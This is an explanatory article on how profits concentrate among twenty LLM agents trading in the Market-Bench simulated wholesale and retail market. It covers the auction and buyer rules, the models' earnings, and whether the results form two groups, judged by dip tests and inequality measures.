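# Winner-take-most outcomes among LLM agents in simulated markets

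## The finding and the ideas needed to follow it

Researchers sometimes have several large language models (LLMs) run competing businesses in a simulated market, give each the same sum of money, and record what each one earns. In some of these markets, a few sellers end up with most of the profit, while the others stay in business with little more than they had at the start. Economists call this outcome winner-take-most. The clearest measurement of it among LLMs comes from Market-Bench, a simulated wholesale and retail market built by a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

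In *Market-Bench*, Zheng, Duan and colleagues (2026) had twenty language models bid against one another for stock and resell it. Each model started with 22,500 units of simulated money and traded for six rounds, and the team ran the experiment ten times. On average, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made a profit of 36,589, more than one and a half times its starting money, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash made 26,104. Together they earned just over half of all the profit in the market. Twelve of the twenty models made a profit of less than a tenth of their starting money, and the last-place model lost 58. All twenty date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures describe an older generation of models.

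### How a language model runs a shop

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and uses that feedback to adapt what it does next. To make an agent out of a language model, a programmer wraps it in a harness, which is ordinary code that writes the prompt, processes the answer, keeps track of the state of the task and calls the model again. The cycle of reasoning, acting and observing then repeats without human intervention. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model reads the state of a task and chooses the next action.

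The shop in Market-Bench consists of a balance of money and a list of goods in stock. Before buying, the agent receives a short text listing its funds, inventory, past sales and the supplier's offers, each with a quantity and a minimum price. It must reply in a fixed format that the program can read, giving a quantity and price for each good it wants. Zheng and colleagues print one such reply from Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 22,500 to spend, the model bid for 110 units of each of two cheap goods at 51 apiece and 75 units of a more expensive one at 151. Each price was one above the supplier's minimum. The bids totaled 22,545, 45 more than the agent had. Bids that exceed the agent's funds win nothing, but this was the first of two bidding rounds, so the agent could still correct itself in the second.

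The selling step uses another call to the model, in which the agent sets a price for each good in its stock and writes a slogan of at most 25 words. In the printed examples, GPT-4o asks 2,500 for a single luxury item under the slogan "Luxury and value, redefined!", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asks 3,000 for the same kind of item and promises "Premium quality at prices that make sense." The agent runs its shop through these bids, prices and slogans. The simulation loop does not train the models, so an agent that changes its prices partway through does so because of the information about earlier sales in its prompt.

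A step is one cycle of the market, in which the sellers buy stock and then sell it. A run is one complete simulation, which in Market-Bench has six steps. All sellers start a run with equal funds and no stock. Money and unsold goods carry over from one step to the next, but nothing carries over between runs. Money earned early in a run is more useful, because a seller can spend earnings from the first step on stock in the five later steps but has no later step in which to spend earnings from the sixth.

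### Three ways to divide a profit of 100

The phrase "winner take most" comes from the study of real industries. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2017), in *Concentrating on the Fall of the Labor Share*, use it for a market where most of the sales can go to a single company or a handful of them. In the average American retail industry, the four largest firms made 15 percent of all sales in 1982 and 30 percent in 2012. Studies of simulated markets usually measure profit instead, which can be low even when sales are high, because a seller can sell many goods at a thin margin. Winner-take-most here means that a few competitors get most of the gains while the others survive.

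In a winner-take-all market, one competitor gets nearly everything. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CompeteAI*, simulated two rival restaurants and counted a run as winner-take-all if one restaurant held more than 80 percent of the customers from the fifth day through the end of the fifteenth. A market with two sellers leaves little room for an outcome between an even contest and a single winner, so showing a leading group requires more sellers.

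A seller can survive without trading competently. Many of the Market-Bench sellers finished near break-even, with roughly the money they started with. Zheng and colleagues give no cut-off, but a gain or loss of less than 10 percent of the starting funds is a reasonable one and includes the twelve lowest-ranked models. A seller can finish in this range by trading a lot at almost no margin or by doing nothing. The experiment had no rent or storage costs, so an agent that never wins any stock keeps its 22,500. A profit close to zero is therefore weak evidence of competent trading, though it would be stronger evidence in a market where idleness costs money.

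Suppose that ten sellers share a total profit of 100. Here are three invented ways in which they might do so.

| Outcome | The ten profits | Top seller's share | Top three sellers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 93, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 93% | 95% |
| Winner-take-most, in two groups | 25, 24, 23, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 25% | 72% |
| Winner-take-most, with one long tail | 32, 23, 17, 9, 7, 5, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 32% | 72% |

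The three leaders take 72 in both of the lower two rows, so the rows are equally top-heavy by that measure, but their shapes differ. In a histogram with bars ten units wide, the two-group market has seven sellers below 10, none from 10 to 19, and three from 20 to 29. The long-tailed market has seven sellers below 10 and one in each of the next three bars. By the definitions in Utah State University's teaching material on histograms, the first shape is bimodal, because it has two peaks, and the second is right-skewed, or lopsided towards high values, because it has a single peak and a long tail on the right.

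The two shapes suggest different causes. An empty middle suggests a threshold that a seller either clears or does not, while a long tail suggests differences of degree, with each seller somewhat better, luckier or richer than the next one down. Zheng and colleagues make the stronger claim, describing "a bimodal distribution of outcomes".

A distribution can have a single peak even when it combines two distinct groups. *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) shows this for human height, the usual classroom example of a distribution with two peaks, one for men and one for women. When two bell curves of equal size and spread are added together, the sum has two peaks only if the means are more than two standard deviations apart. This is because each curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its mean and upwards beyond that, and the sum can dip halfway between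 the means only if both curves bend upwards there. When the groups differ in size or spread, the condition is more complicated but similar in scale. In the American survey data used in the paper, young men averaged 69.3 inches and young women 64.1, a difference of 5.2 inches. Two peaks would have required about 6.1, so the combined distribution has only one.

Small samples can also mislead in the other direction, by showing two peaks within a single group. Schilling and colleagues reproduce a 1914 photograph of 175 students at a Connecticut agricultural college, standing in rows by height. The rows form two peaks, even though all the students were men. Market-Bench has only twenty sellers, so a gap in the ranking could be an accident of which models the team included. A good argument for two groups would need support besides the gap, such as a mechanism known to separate sellers that way.

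### How a difference in growth becomes a difference in wealth

Zheng and colleagues describe the leading models as compounding their capital. Capital compounds when the profit from one round is reinvested and increases the profit of the next. Savings accounts grow in the same way. In an example from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's page *How does compound interest work?*, $1,000 at 5 percent a year becomes $1,050 after one year and $1,102.50 after two. The second year brings in $2.50 more than the first because the first year's interest also earns interest.

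For example, two sellers might each start with 100, trade for six rounds and put all their profits back into stock. One earns 15 percent a round, so it has 115 after the first round, 132 after the second and 231 after the sixth. The other earns 1 percent a round and finishes with 106. The gap between them grows from 14 after one round to 125 after six. If both had set their profits aside and traded with the original 100 every time, they would have finished with 190 and 106, so reinvestment adds 41 for the first seller and almost nothing for the second.

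These rates are close to what the Market-Bench profits imply. If growth had been steady, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average profit would correspond to about 17 percent a step, and a mid-ranked seller's to about 1 percent. But the totals can't show that profits compounded, because a seller that made 6,100 in every step, with no growth, would end up with the same profit as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at each step and checking whether a richer seller could find more stock to buy.

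Compounding alone cannot separate two sellers who start with equal funds and earn the same rate. It widens the gap in funds that a difference in rates creates, but something else has to produce that difference in rates. It also tends to stretch the top of the range without emptying the middle, so it is more likely to produce a long tail than two separate groups. That changes if having more money raises the rate itself, for instance because a rich seller can outbid a poor one for the goods with the best margins. Even an accidental early lead could then be enough to make two equal sellers diverge.

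### From two restaurants to twenty sellers

Sociologists use the term "Matthew effect" for a process in which an early advantage brings further advantages, and it appeared among LLM agents before Market-Bench existed. In 2023 Zhao and colleagues put GPT-4 in charge of two restaurants in a simulated town. The restaurant that drew more customers early on received more and better reviews, which drew still more customers. At the 2026 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Zheng and colleagues reported that in a field of twenty, a small subset of sellers gained capital while many roughly broke even.

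The split between sellers in Market-Bench could arise from competition for scarce stock, competition for customers, the winnings that sellers carry forward, or several of these together. Feedback from customers can cause a split in the restaurant market, but this does not establish that it is the cause in Market-Bench, where sellers must first win their goods at auction.

Profit may not measure ability, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's first place in the ranking does not prove that it was the best trader of the twenty. Economists face a similar problem with real firms. Autor and colleagues weigh two kinds of explanation for rising concentration in American industries: more productive firms capture more of the market, or dominant firms have become better at keeping rivals out. They found that the manufacturing industries where concentration rose most were also those where productivity rose most, which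 fits the first explanation better. The restaurant simulation gives a reason not to assume the same of language models. Both restaurants ran on the same version of GPT-4, so a more capable model cannot explain why one of them took nearly all the customers.

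## The simulated market in which the split was measured

Market-Bench has one supplier, twenty sellers and 200 buyers. A seller can fall behind by failing to get goods from the supplier or failing to sell them to buyers, so the rules for buying and selling limit the possible explanations of the split. Every run repeats the same cycle six times. The supplier publishes its offers, the sellers bid twice, the program allocates the goods, the sellers set prices and write slogans, the buyers shop, and the program updates the accounts. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a partially observable Markov game, a mathematical model in which several players act on a changing situation that each sees only in part.

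### What the supplier offers

In each step the supplier offers eight goods. Each good has a reserve price, the lowest price at which the supplier will sell it.

| Goods | Units offered per step | Reserve price per unit | Total value at reserve prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two commodities | 400 | 50 | 20,000 |
| Three standard goods | 400 | 150 | 60,000 |
| Two luxury goods | 150 | 800 | 120,000 |
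| One "Veblen" good | 50 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| All eight | 1,000 | | 300,000 |

The expensive goods, luxury and Veblen, make up a fifth of the units but 73 percent of the value. A Veblen good is one that people want more when its price is higher, as with some status symbols. In Market-Bench the term is only a label, because buyers look for the lowest price on every good.

Each seller starts with α × V / m in money, where V is the total value of the goods at reserve prices (300,000 in the table), m is the number of sellers and α is a multiplier, here 1.5. That comes to 22,500 each and 450,000 in all, enough for the sellers together to buy all the goods one and a half times over at reserve prices.

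### Two rounds of bidding

An agent's bids must satisfy a budget constraint:

q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q₈p₈ ≤ F

Here q₁ is the number of units of the first good that the seller requests, p₁ is the price it offers per unit, and so on through the eighth good. F is the money the seller has. The program counts every bid at its full cost, whether or not the bid would win, so a seller cannot bid more than it has in the hope of winning only part of what it requests. With 22,500, a seller could request eleven units of the Veblen good, 28 units of one luxury good, or the whole supply of both commodities, but any of these would leave it little money for other bids.

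Gemini 2.5 Pro's sample bid of 5,610 for each of the two commodities and 11,325 for a standard good broke this rule by 45. If this had been its final bid, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which went on to earn the most, would have entered the first selling stage with no goods. It could have fixed the problem by requesting one unit fewer of the standard good or by bidding the exact reserve prices, which the rules allow.

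Only bids from the second round count, so the first round serves as practice. After the first round, the program checks the bids and writes a new prompt based on the results, including a line that shows whether the agent's most recent bid overspent. The prompt also lists the other rules. An agent may bid only on the goods on offer, in whole numbers, at or above the reserve price, and it must reply in valid JSON, a data format in which one misplaced comma can make the whole reply unreadable. Zheng and colleagues attribute one model's complete absence from the market to invalid bids.

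### Who gets the goods

For each good, the program sorts the bids from the highest price to the lowest, breaks ties at random and works down the list until the supply runs out. Each winner receives the quantity it requested, or whatever is left, and pays the price it bid.

Suppose three sellers each want 60 units of a standard good, and the supplier has 133. They bid 170, 160 and 155 per unit. The two higher bidders get 60 units each, and the lowest bidder gets the remaining 13 for a total of 2,015. A fourth seller who bid 154 would get nothing, so a difference of 1 in the bid can decide whether a seller has anything to sell.

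Economists call this a first-price auction, because winners pay their own bids. In a second-price auction, a winner pays the highest losing bid, and the best strategy is to bid what the goods are worth. Zheng and colleagues chose the first-price rule to make the task harder. To make a profit, a bidder has to offer less than the goods are worth and guess how much less it can offer without losing to its rivals.

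### Prices and slogans

In the selling stage, the agent sees its money, its stock and the record of earlier sales. In one printed example, a seller has 10,000 in cash and 45 units of stock: 19 units each of two standard goods, three each of the two luxury goods and one unit of the Veblen good. The stock is worth 12,500 at reserve prices, exactly the amount the seller has spent from its starting money, so it evidently paid the minimum for everything.

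In its reply, GPT-4o adds a third to the reserve price of the standard goods and a quarter to that of the others. If everything sold, the seller would take in 16,100 and make a profit of 3,600. In another printed reply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 adds exactly half to the reserve price of every good. A buyer who saw both sellers would choose GPT-4o for any good that both had in stock.

The prompt tells the agent that it does not know the buyers' tastes and should infer them from the market history, which contains the prices, slogans and sales of earlier steps. The history is empty in the first step, so the opening prices and slogans are guesses. From the second step on, the agents can learn from one another's slogans, which soon become very similar.

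The team set the models' temperature to 0, which makes a language model always choose the most likely next word. Every run also begins with the same information, so a model's opening bid should be almost identical in all ten runs, although commercial models can vary slightly even at this setting. Most of the variation between runs must therefore come from random tie-breaks and random differences among buyers. The ten runs show how one opening strategy per model fares under different luck, but they provide little evidence of how much a model's strategy might vary.

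### Which sellers a buyer sees

The buyers are ordinary code. In each step the program creates 200 of them and gives each one a persona, a short text that describes its tastes. There are four types of persona: thrifty, ethical, hype and quality. The ethical persona, for example, uses words such as "green" and "fair", and the hype persona uses "exclusive" and "limited".

A buyer first draws a consideration set from the twenty sellers and compares only the sellers in it. The term comes from marketing research, where *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets* (Hauser and Wernerfelt, 1990) uses it for the brands that a consumer seriously considers when making a purchase. In Market-Bench, a slogan can affect only whether a seller gets into a buyer's set.

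The program uses an embedding model to turn each slogan and each persona into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then measures how closely a slogan matches a persona by treating the two lists as arrows and taking the cosine of the angle between them. The result, Sim, is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The seller's attention weight for that buyer is

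w = exp(λ × Sim / τ)

where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. The symbol λ is the buyer's sensitivity to slogans, from 0.2 for thrifty buyers to 0.9 for hype buyers. The symbol τ is a scaling factor, set to 1. It is also called a temperature but has nothing to do with the temperature of the language models. A lower τ would magnify the differences between slogans. The higher a seller's weight, the more likely the buyer is to draw it.

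The number of sellers in the set is

n = min(m, max(1, ⌈ρ × K⌉))

where ρ is the buyer's patience, between 0 and 1, K is the largest permitted set, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The rest of the formula keeps the number between one and m, the number of sellers. With ρ at 0.6 and both K and m at 20, every buyer sees 12 of the 20 sellers.

Human shoppers usually consider far fewer options. Hauser and Wernerfelt collected published measurements, including a median of four shampoos in a market with more than thirty. *Empirical Search and Consideration Sets* (Honka, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest, 2019) gives the usual range as two to five. These studies mostly count brands, while Market-Bench counts shops, so the comparison is rough.

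The more sellers a buyer sees, the harder it is for an expensive seller to avoid comparison with a cheap one. If all sellers have equal weights, a buyer who sees 12 of the 20 has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of the three cheapest. A buyer who saw only four would have a 51 percent chance.

### How little a slogan can change

Zheng and colleagues report each model's average match score, the mean of Sim over the buyers it dealt with. The scores range from 0.639 to 0.691, a gap of only 0.052. For a hype buyer, the lowest score gives a weight of exp(0.9 × 0.639), or 1.777, and the highest gives exp(0.9 × 0.691), or 1.863, which is about 5 percent higher. The difference is smaller for every other buyer type.

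| Buyer type | Share of buyers | Sensitivity (λ) | Advantage in weight of the best average score over the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifty | 40% | 0.2 | 1.0% |
| Ethical | 30% | 0.8 | 4.2% |
| Hype | 20% | 0.9 | 4.8% |
| Quality | 10% | 0.5 | 2.6% |

The effect on a seller's visibility is smaller still, because each buyer sees most of the sellers. Suppose the program draws the twelve sellers one at a time, without repeats, and nineteen sellers have equal weights while the other has a weight 4.8 percent higher. That seller would appear in just under 62 percent of the sets, instead of 60 percent.

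These scores are averages, so a slogan aimed at one type of buyer could have a larger advantage with that type. But even for a hype buyer, the formula would give a slogan with a perfect match of 1 only about two and a half times the weight of one with a match of 0.

The effect of slogans depends heavily on the settings. If τ were 0.1 instead of 1, the same gap of 0.052 would give the best slogan a 60 percent advantage with hype buyers. If patience were 1 instead of 0.6, every buyer would see all twenty sellers, and slogans would make no difference.

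Zheng and colleagues present the attention weight as a way to make language matter financially. But in their results, match scores have a rank correlation of only 0.16 with profit, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. This is unsurprising, because the calculation above shows that even an excellent slogan writer would gain little under these settings. The weak correlation is therefore poor evidence about the value of persuasive writing in other markets.

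Text can matter more when the buyers are language models. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store where a model looked at eight products and bought one. They had another model rewrite one product's description using data on competitors' sales. The rewrite raised the product's market share by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on which model was shopping, though the increase was statistically significant in only a quarter of the experiments. The average gain was substantial, since an even split would give each product 12.5 percent.

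Allouah and colleagues also fitted exponential weights, similar in form to Market-Bench's, to the shopping models' choices. Moving a product from the bottom row of the page to the top row multiplied its weight by 3.4 when Claude Sonnet 4 was shopping and by 1.4 when Gemini 2.5 Flash was. The largest corresponding multiplier for average slogans in Market-Bench is 1.05. The weight in Market-Bench affects only which sellers a buyer sees, while the weight in the mock store determines the purchase itself.

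### The cheapest seller in view gets the sale

Once a buyer has drawn its set, slogans no longer matter. For each good it wants, the buyer looks at the sellers in its set that have posted a price and have the good in stock. It buys from the cheapest of these until it has enough or the stock runs out.

This rule pushes sellers to undercut one another. In the extreme case, called Bertrand competition, sellers of identical goods cut prices until almost no profit is left. Limited stock weakens this pressure in Market-Bench, because a cheap seller with three units can sell only three, and the remaining demand goes to more expensive sellers.

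The published rule also has no maximum price. A buyer who sees only one seller with the good in stock would pay whatever that seller asks, so a seller with little competition could charge far more than it paid for the good.

A diagram in the paper shows a buyer who does not follow the stated rule of buying from the cheapest seller first. The buyer wants four gems. One seller has one gem at 2,700, another has two at 2,900 each, and the third has three at 2,500 each. The buyer takes all the gems from the first two sellers, whose slogans match its tastes, and only one from the cheapest seller, for a total of 11,000. Under the rule, a buyer who saw all three sellers would take three gems at 2,500 and one at 2,700, for a total of 10,200. The diagram is probably only a loose illustration, because the main text and the step-by-step algorithm in the appendix both put the cheapest seller first.

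### Keeping the accounts

At the end of each step, the program checks for bankruptcy and records the results. Storage is free, so a seller's profit for the step is its revenue minus the cost of the goods it sold. This formula leaves out the cost of unsold goods, so a seller that ends a run with leftover stock has less money than its profit suggests.

The program also records how much demand each seller attracted and how much of it the seller served. The fill rate is the demand served divided by the demand attracted. The stockout rate is the share of purchase attempts that failed because the seller had no stock. Zheng and colleagues do not explain how such attempts arise when buyers consider only sellers with stock. Presumably the program also counts demand directed at visible sellers with no stock.

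Under the default settings, no seller can go bankrupt, so the weaker sellers are guaranteed to survive. The paper presents bankruptcy as a hard constraint on the agents and defines it as having less than zero money, but sellers cannot spend more than they have, have no running costs, and cannot set negative prices. A seller that spent everything on goods nobody bought would still not be in debt.

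### What is scarce

The market as a whole has enough goods, although Zheng and colleagues explain their results largely by scarcity. They set total demand at 0.95 times supply, so in each step buyers want 950 units and the supplier offers 1,000. If the sellers bought everything in all six steps, they would have at least 300 units left at the end.

Goods are scarce only relative to the money sellers can spend on them. An equal share would be 50 units per seller, which would cost an average of 15,000 at reserve prices, and every seller can afford that at the start. But if fourteen sellers spent all their money at reserve prices, they could buy the entire supply and leave the other six with nothing.

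The shortage is also uneven across goods. All 400 commodity units cost 20,000 at reserve prices, so one seller could buy them all in the first step. Gemini 2.5 Pro's sample bid was for 295 units, nearly 30 percent of all units in the market. The luxury and Veblen goods cost 220,000, almost the combined starting money of ten sellers. Whether a seller finds enough stock therefore depends on which goods it bids for, how many rivals want the same ones and how much they offer.

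### One market, six steps and buyers without memory

The experiments used a single configuration. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore others, such as markets with supply far below or far above demand. It is therefore hard to know which settings the split depends on, but the starting money may well be one of them. If each seller had begun with half as much, the sellers together would have had 225,000, too little to buy all the goods even at reserve prices. Some stock would have gone unsold in the first auction, and a seller that lost the bidding for one good could more easily have found another.

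The simulation's short length is another limit. Six steps can show a gap opening between sellers, but not whether it would keep widening, level off or close as the weaker sellers learned from the market history. The team suggests longer runs and random changes in supply as future work.

The buyers are artificial too. The team fixed the proportions of the four types, and each buyer purchases a single item and has no memory of earlier purchases. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates more realistic shoppers. In its market, language models run two coffee farms, two roasters and two retailers for 90 simulated days. Shoppers buy less when prices rise and won't pay above a certain limit. They go to the other retailer when one is sold out, and a retailer that always has a product in stock gradually gains regular customers for it. The firms also have daily running costs,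 and a scripted roaster that only waited lost $2,806. But CoffeeBench has only two firms at each stage of the supply chain, so it cannot show whether a leading group would form among many competing sellers.

The buyers' lack of memory makes Market-Bench less realistic, but it leaves fewer possible causes for the split. Buyers cannot become loyal to a seller, avoid one that had sold out or share a good review, so the feedback that filled one of the two simulated restaurants and emptied the other cannot occur here. A successful step can help a seller later only through the money it earned, the stock it has left and the sales history in the agents' prompts.

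## What the twenty models earned and whether they form two groups

Over the six steps of an average run, the twenty sellers in Market-Bench turned 450,000 of starting money into about 569,000. An even split of the profit would have given each seller 5,969, a return of 27 percent. Six models earned more than that and fourteen earned less.

The table gives averages over ten runs from Zheng and colleagues. Return is a seller's profit divided by its starting 22,500, and margin is its profit divided by its revenue. Bid efficiency measures how well a seller buys stock, and a seller that won every unit it requested at the reserve price would score 1.

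| Model | Average profit | Return | Margin | Bid efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36,589 | 163% | 16.7% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26,104 | 116% | 19.0% | 0.80 |
| o3 | 13,368 | 59% | 9.7% | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10,619 | 47% | 15.8% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 7,619 | 34% | 11.7% | 0.45 |
| Phi-4 | 7,565 | 34% | 11.0% | 0.39 |
| The other fourteen | 3,402 to -58 | 15% to -0.3% | 8.5% to -0.4% | 0 to 0.44 |

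The median profit, halfway between tenth and eleventh place, is 1,648, or about 7 percent of the starting money.

The Market-Bench ranking is already out of date. *E-Commerce Bench*, a simulated online business from August 2026, covers eighteen newer models. The highest earner, GPT-5.6 Sol, grew an opening stake of 100,000 into 1,431,425 over a simulated year. The two benchmarks' rules differ too much to compare returns, but the distribution of earnings in Market-Bench might still hold for newer models.

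Zheng and colleagues think reasoning training explains the ranking better than size does. The top three models all work through a problem in text before they answer. Phi-4, a Microsoft model with only 14 billion parameters, earned almost as much as GPT-4o, while DeepSeek V3.2, with 671 billion, earned 616. But QwenLong L1, also trained as a reasoning model, came ninth with 2,242. The twenty models come from different companies and differ in too many ways for the ranking to isolate one cause.

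### Sales and margins

Dividing each model's profit by its margin gives a rough estimate of its revenue. It is rough because the average margin over ten runs may not equal average profit divided by average revenue. Estimated revenue over the six steps was about 219,000 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 138,000 each for Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3. Flash made nearly twice o3's profit on similar revenue because it kept 19 percent of its revenue as profit, while o3 kept less than 10 percent.

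o3 also had the highest fill rate, at 42 percent, against 22 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zheng and colleagues suggest that o3 gave up margin for volume, by bidding high, pricing low or both.

The revenue estimates also show differences among the sellers that finished near break-even. Some traded a fair amount at thin margins. ERNIE 4.5 300B, a model from Baidu, sold about 37,000 worth of goods and kept 3.7 percent, a profit of 1,360. DeepSeek V3.2 had a better margin, 7.2 percent, but sales of less than 9,000. Qwen3 30B-A3B sold nothing in any run and made a profit of exactly zero.

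### Looking for a gap

Zheng and colleagues use "bimodal" for two different quantities. They apply it to the sellers' financial results in their conclusion, and to bid efficiency and fill rates in their analysis of the auction, with some sellers obtaining stock and others "near-zero". The published averages support the second use better than the first.

In a histogram of the profits with bars 10,000 wide, sixteen models fall below 10,000, two between 10,000 and 20,000, one between 20,000 and 30,000, and one between 30,000 and 40,000. The distribution has a single peak and a long tail. Narrower bars would leave some gaps, but the models above those gaps have few or no others near them.

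The widest gap in the ranking, 12,736, separates Gemini 2.5 Flash from o3. But the two Gemini models above that gap are 10,485 apart, so they hardly form a cluster. Profits also drop from 7,565 for Phi-4 to 3,402 for the next model. Splitting the ranking there would leave six models in the top group, and the richest of them made almost five times as much as the poorest. The ranking could be divided at either gap, but the profits give no strong reason to prefer one over the other.

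Bid efficiency has a clearer break, between 0.45 and 0.70. Three models score from 0.70 to 0.80, and the other seventeen score from 0 to 0.45. But those seventeen are spread across that range, and "near-zero" is a poor description of most of them.

Profits also don't show the same break as bid efficiency. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a bid efficiency of 0.41, earned 79 percent as much as o3, which scored 0.70. InternLM2.5 20B had a slightly higher bid efficiency than Sonnet 4.5, at 0.44, but earned only 1,154. If success in the auction does divide sellers into two groups, something after the auction makes that division less clear in their profits.

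### The dip test

*The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) presents a formal test for whether a sample has more than one peak. The test starts from the cumulative curve of the data. For the twenty profits, this curve is a staircase that runs from the lowest profit to the highest and rises by one twentieth at each model. It climbs steeply where profits are close together and is almost flat where they are far apart.

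If a distribution has one peak, its cumulative curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. With two peaks, the curve is steep, then flatter, then steep again. The test finds the single-peaked curve that stays closest to the staircase. The dip is the largest vertical distance between that curve and the staircase.

MIT's *Unimodality and the Dip Statistic; Handout I* (2015) proves that the dip of n different values is at least 1/(2n), which is 0.025 for twenty sellers, and at most 0.25. Reaching 0.25 requires two tight clusters of equal size. The dip is at its minimum when the gaps between neighboring values shrink steadily up to some point and grow steadily after it. A tail therefore counts as part of a single peak, however long it is. The Market-Bench profits come fairly close to this pattern. Five lie between 1,000 and 1,500, and the gaps tend to widen from there up to 36,589.

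To judge whether a dip is large, a researcher compares it with the dips of random samples from a flat distribution, in which every value within a range is equally likely. In large samples, this is the single-peaked shape that is hardest to distinguish from two peaks. If fewer than 5 percent of the flat samples have a dip as large as the one in the data, the researcher usually rejects the idea of a single peak. Course material from MIT gives an approximate formula for the 5 percent cut-off:

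cut-off ≈ (0.5459 − 0.3381/√n) / √n

With n at 20, the formula gives 0.105. This is only a rough guide, because the fit used samples of 500 to 5,000.

The dip calculated from the published averages is about 0.055 for profit and 0.065 for bid efficiency, both well below the cut-off. The profit value comes from the bottom of the ranking, not the top. The four lowest profits, from -58 to 335, are a little below the main group, which starts at about 1,000, and they affect the test as a small second cluster would.

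Another common measure, the bimodality coefficient, gives the opposite result. It adds 1 to the square of a sample's skewness (its lopsidedness) and divides the sum by the sample's kurtosis, which reflects the weight of its tails. Researchers take a value above 0.555 as a sign of two peaks, and the Market-Bench profits score about 0.73 after a correction for the small sample. But a strongly lopsided distribution can score high with only one peak, and these profits are very lopsided. *Good things peak in pairs*, a methodological note on the coefficient, recommends checking skewness separately and looking at the data when the two measures disagree. The profits here look like one peak with a long tail.

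### Why twenty averages cannot settle the matter

The low dip does not prove that the sellers form one group, because the test could hardly have detected a small elite among twenty sellers. Even if three leaders had identical profits and the other seventeen had identical profits far below them, the dip would be only 0.075, half the smaller group's share of sellers. By the approximate cut-off, the test could detect a leading group only if it had at least five members.

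Larger samples can be inconclusive too. In *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations*, Mächler applies the test to 63 observations from Hartigan and Hartigan's work. The dip is 0.060, and about 9 percent of samples from a flat distribution would have one at least as large, so the test doesn't rule out a single peak. The result is clear for a larger data set, 272 waiting times between eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, which is a standard example of two peaks. Only about 0.2 percent of samples from a flat distribution would have so large a dip.

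*Z-Dip* (Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti, 2025) compares the dip test with a standardized version of it on 117,457 distributions of political opinion among YouTube users. The two versions disagreed in 450 cases, half of which had 11 or fewer observations. With so few values, a rounding difference can change the result. On simulated data with two well-separated groups holding 70 and 30 percent of the points, 50 points were enough for the test to detect the split every time.

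Averaging across runs can also hide whether the models form two groups within each run. A model that earns 20,000 in one run and nothing in the other nine has the same average profit, 2,000, as a model that earns 2,000 every time. If each run had a few big winners but the winners changed, the averages could form a smooth tail even though every run had two groups. If luck changed the results little from run to run, the averages would represent each run fairly. Zheng and colleagues publish average profits without the spread between runs, so either is possible.

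The paper also reports the risk-adjusted return, a model's average profit per step divided by the standard deviation of its profits across steps. For GPT-4o the ratio is 0.71. Its average profit was about 1,270 a step, so the standard deviation was roughly 1,800. This standard deviation reflects both luck and any trend over the six steps, and it is not a measure of the spread between runs. Still, it suggests that GPT-4o's lead of 54 over Phi-4 means very little.

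The experiment's ten runs of twenty sellers produced 200 separate profits, which would allow a better test. The approximate cut-off for 200 values is 0.037, and an elite of three in every twenty sellers could produce a dip of up to 0.075, so the test would have a good chance of detecting such a group. The result would still need to be interpreted carefully, because the test assumes independent observations, but sellers in the same run compete for stock and customers.

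### Three measures of inequality

Results are unequal whether or not the sellers form two groups, and Zheng and colleagues track the inequality over time with several standard measures.

The Gini coefficient is the average difference in holdings between two sellers picked at random, divided by twice the average holding. The same seller can be picked twice. If two sellers hold 30 and 10, half the draws give a difference of 20 and half give zero, so the average difference is 10. The average holding is 20, so the coefficient is 10/40, or 0.25. The coefficient is 0 when all sellers hold the same amount, and it would be 0.95 if one of twenty sellers held everything.

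The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, is the sum of the squared market shares. A market split equally among ten sellers has an HHI of 10 × 0.1², or 0.1. If one of them grew to half the market and the other nine split the rest equally, the HHI would rise to 0.28, because squaring gives large sellers more weight. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized sellers that would produce the same HHI. With twenty sellers, the lowest possible HHI is 0.05.

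The top-four share simply adds up the shares of the four largest sellers, and for twenty equal sellers it is 0.20.

None of these measures can show that a market has two groups. The invented ten-seller market with two separate groups, described earlier, has a Gini coefficient of 0.44 and an HHI of 0.18, while the one with a single long tail is higher on both, at 0.53 and 0.20. Rising inequality in Market-Bench is therefore evidence for a winner-take-most outcome, but it does not show whether there are two groups.

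Zheng and colleagues report that over the six steps, the Gini coefficient rose from about 0.07 to 0.21 and the top-four share from about 0.23 to 0.33. The HHI stayed between about 0.08 and 0.10, which they describe as the competitive range. They conclude that a leading tier formed without a monopoly.

### Wealth, revenue and profit

The next table applies the three measures to each seller's final wealth, revenue and profit, because the results depend on which of these is used. All values in the middle three columns are calculated from the published averages. Wealth here means starting funds plus profit, which in effect counts unsold stock at the price the seller paid for it. Revenue is estimated from profit and margin.

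| Measure | Twenty equal sellers | Final wealth | Revenue | Profit | Reported by Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-four share | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.23 rising to 0.33 |
| HHI | 0.05 | 0.055 | 0.097 | 0.173 | about 0.08 to 0.10 |
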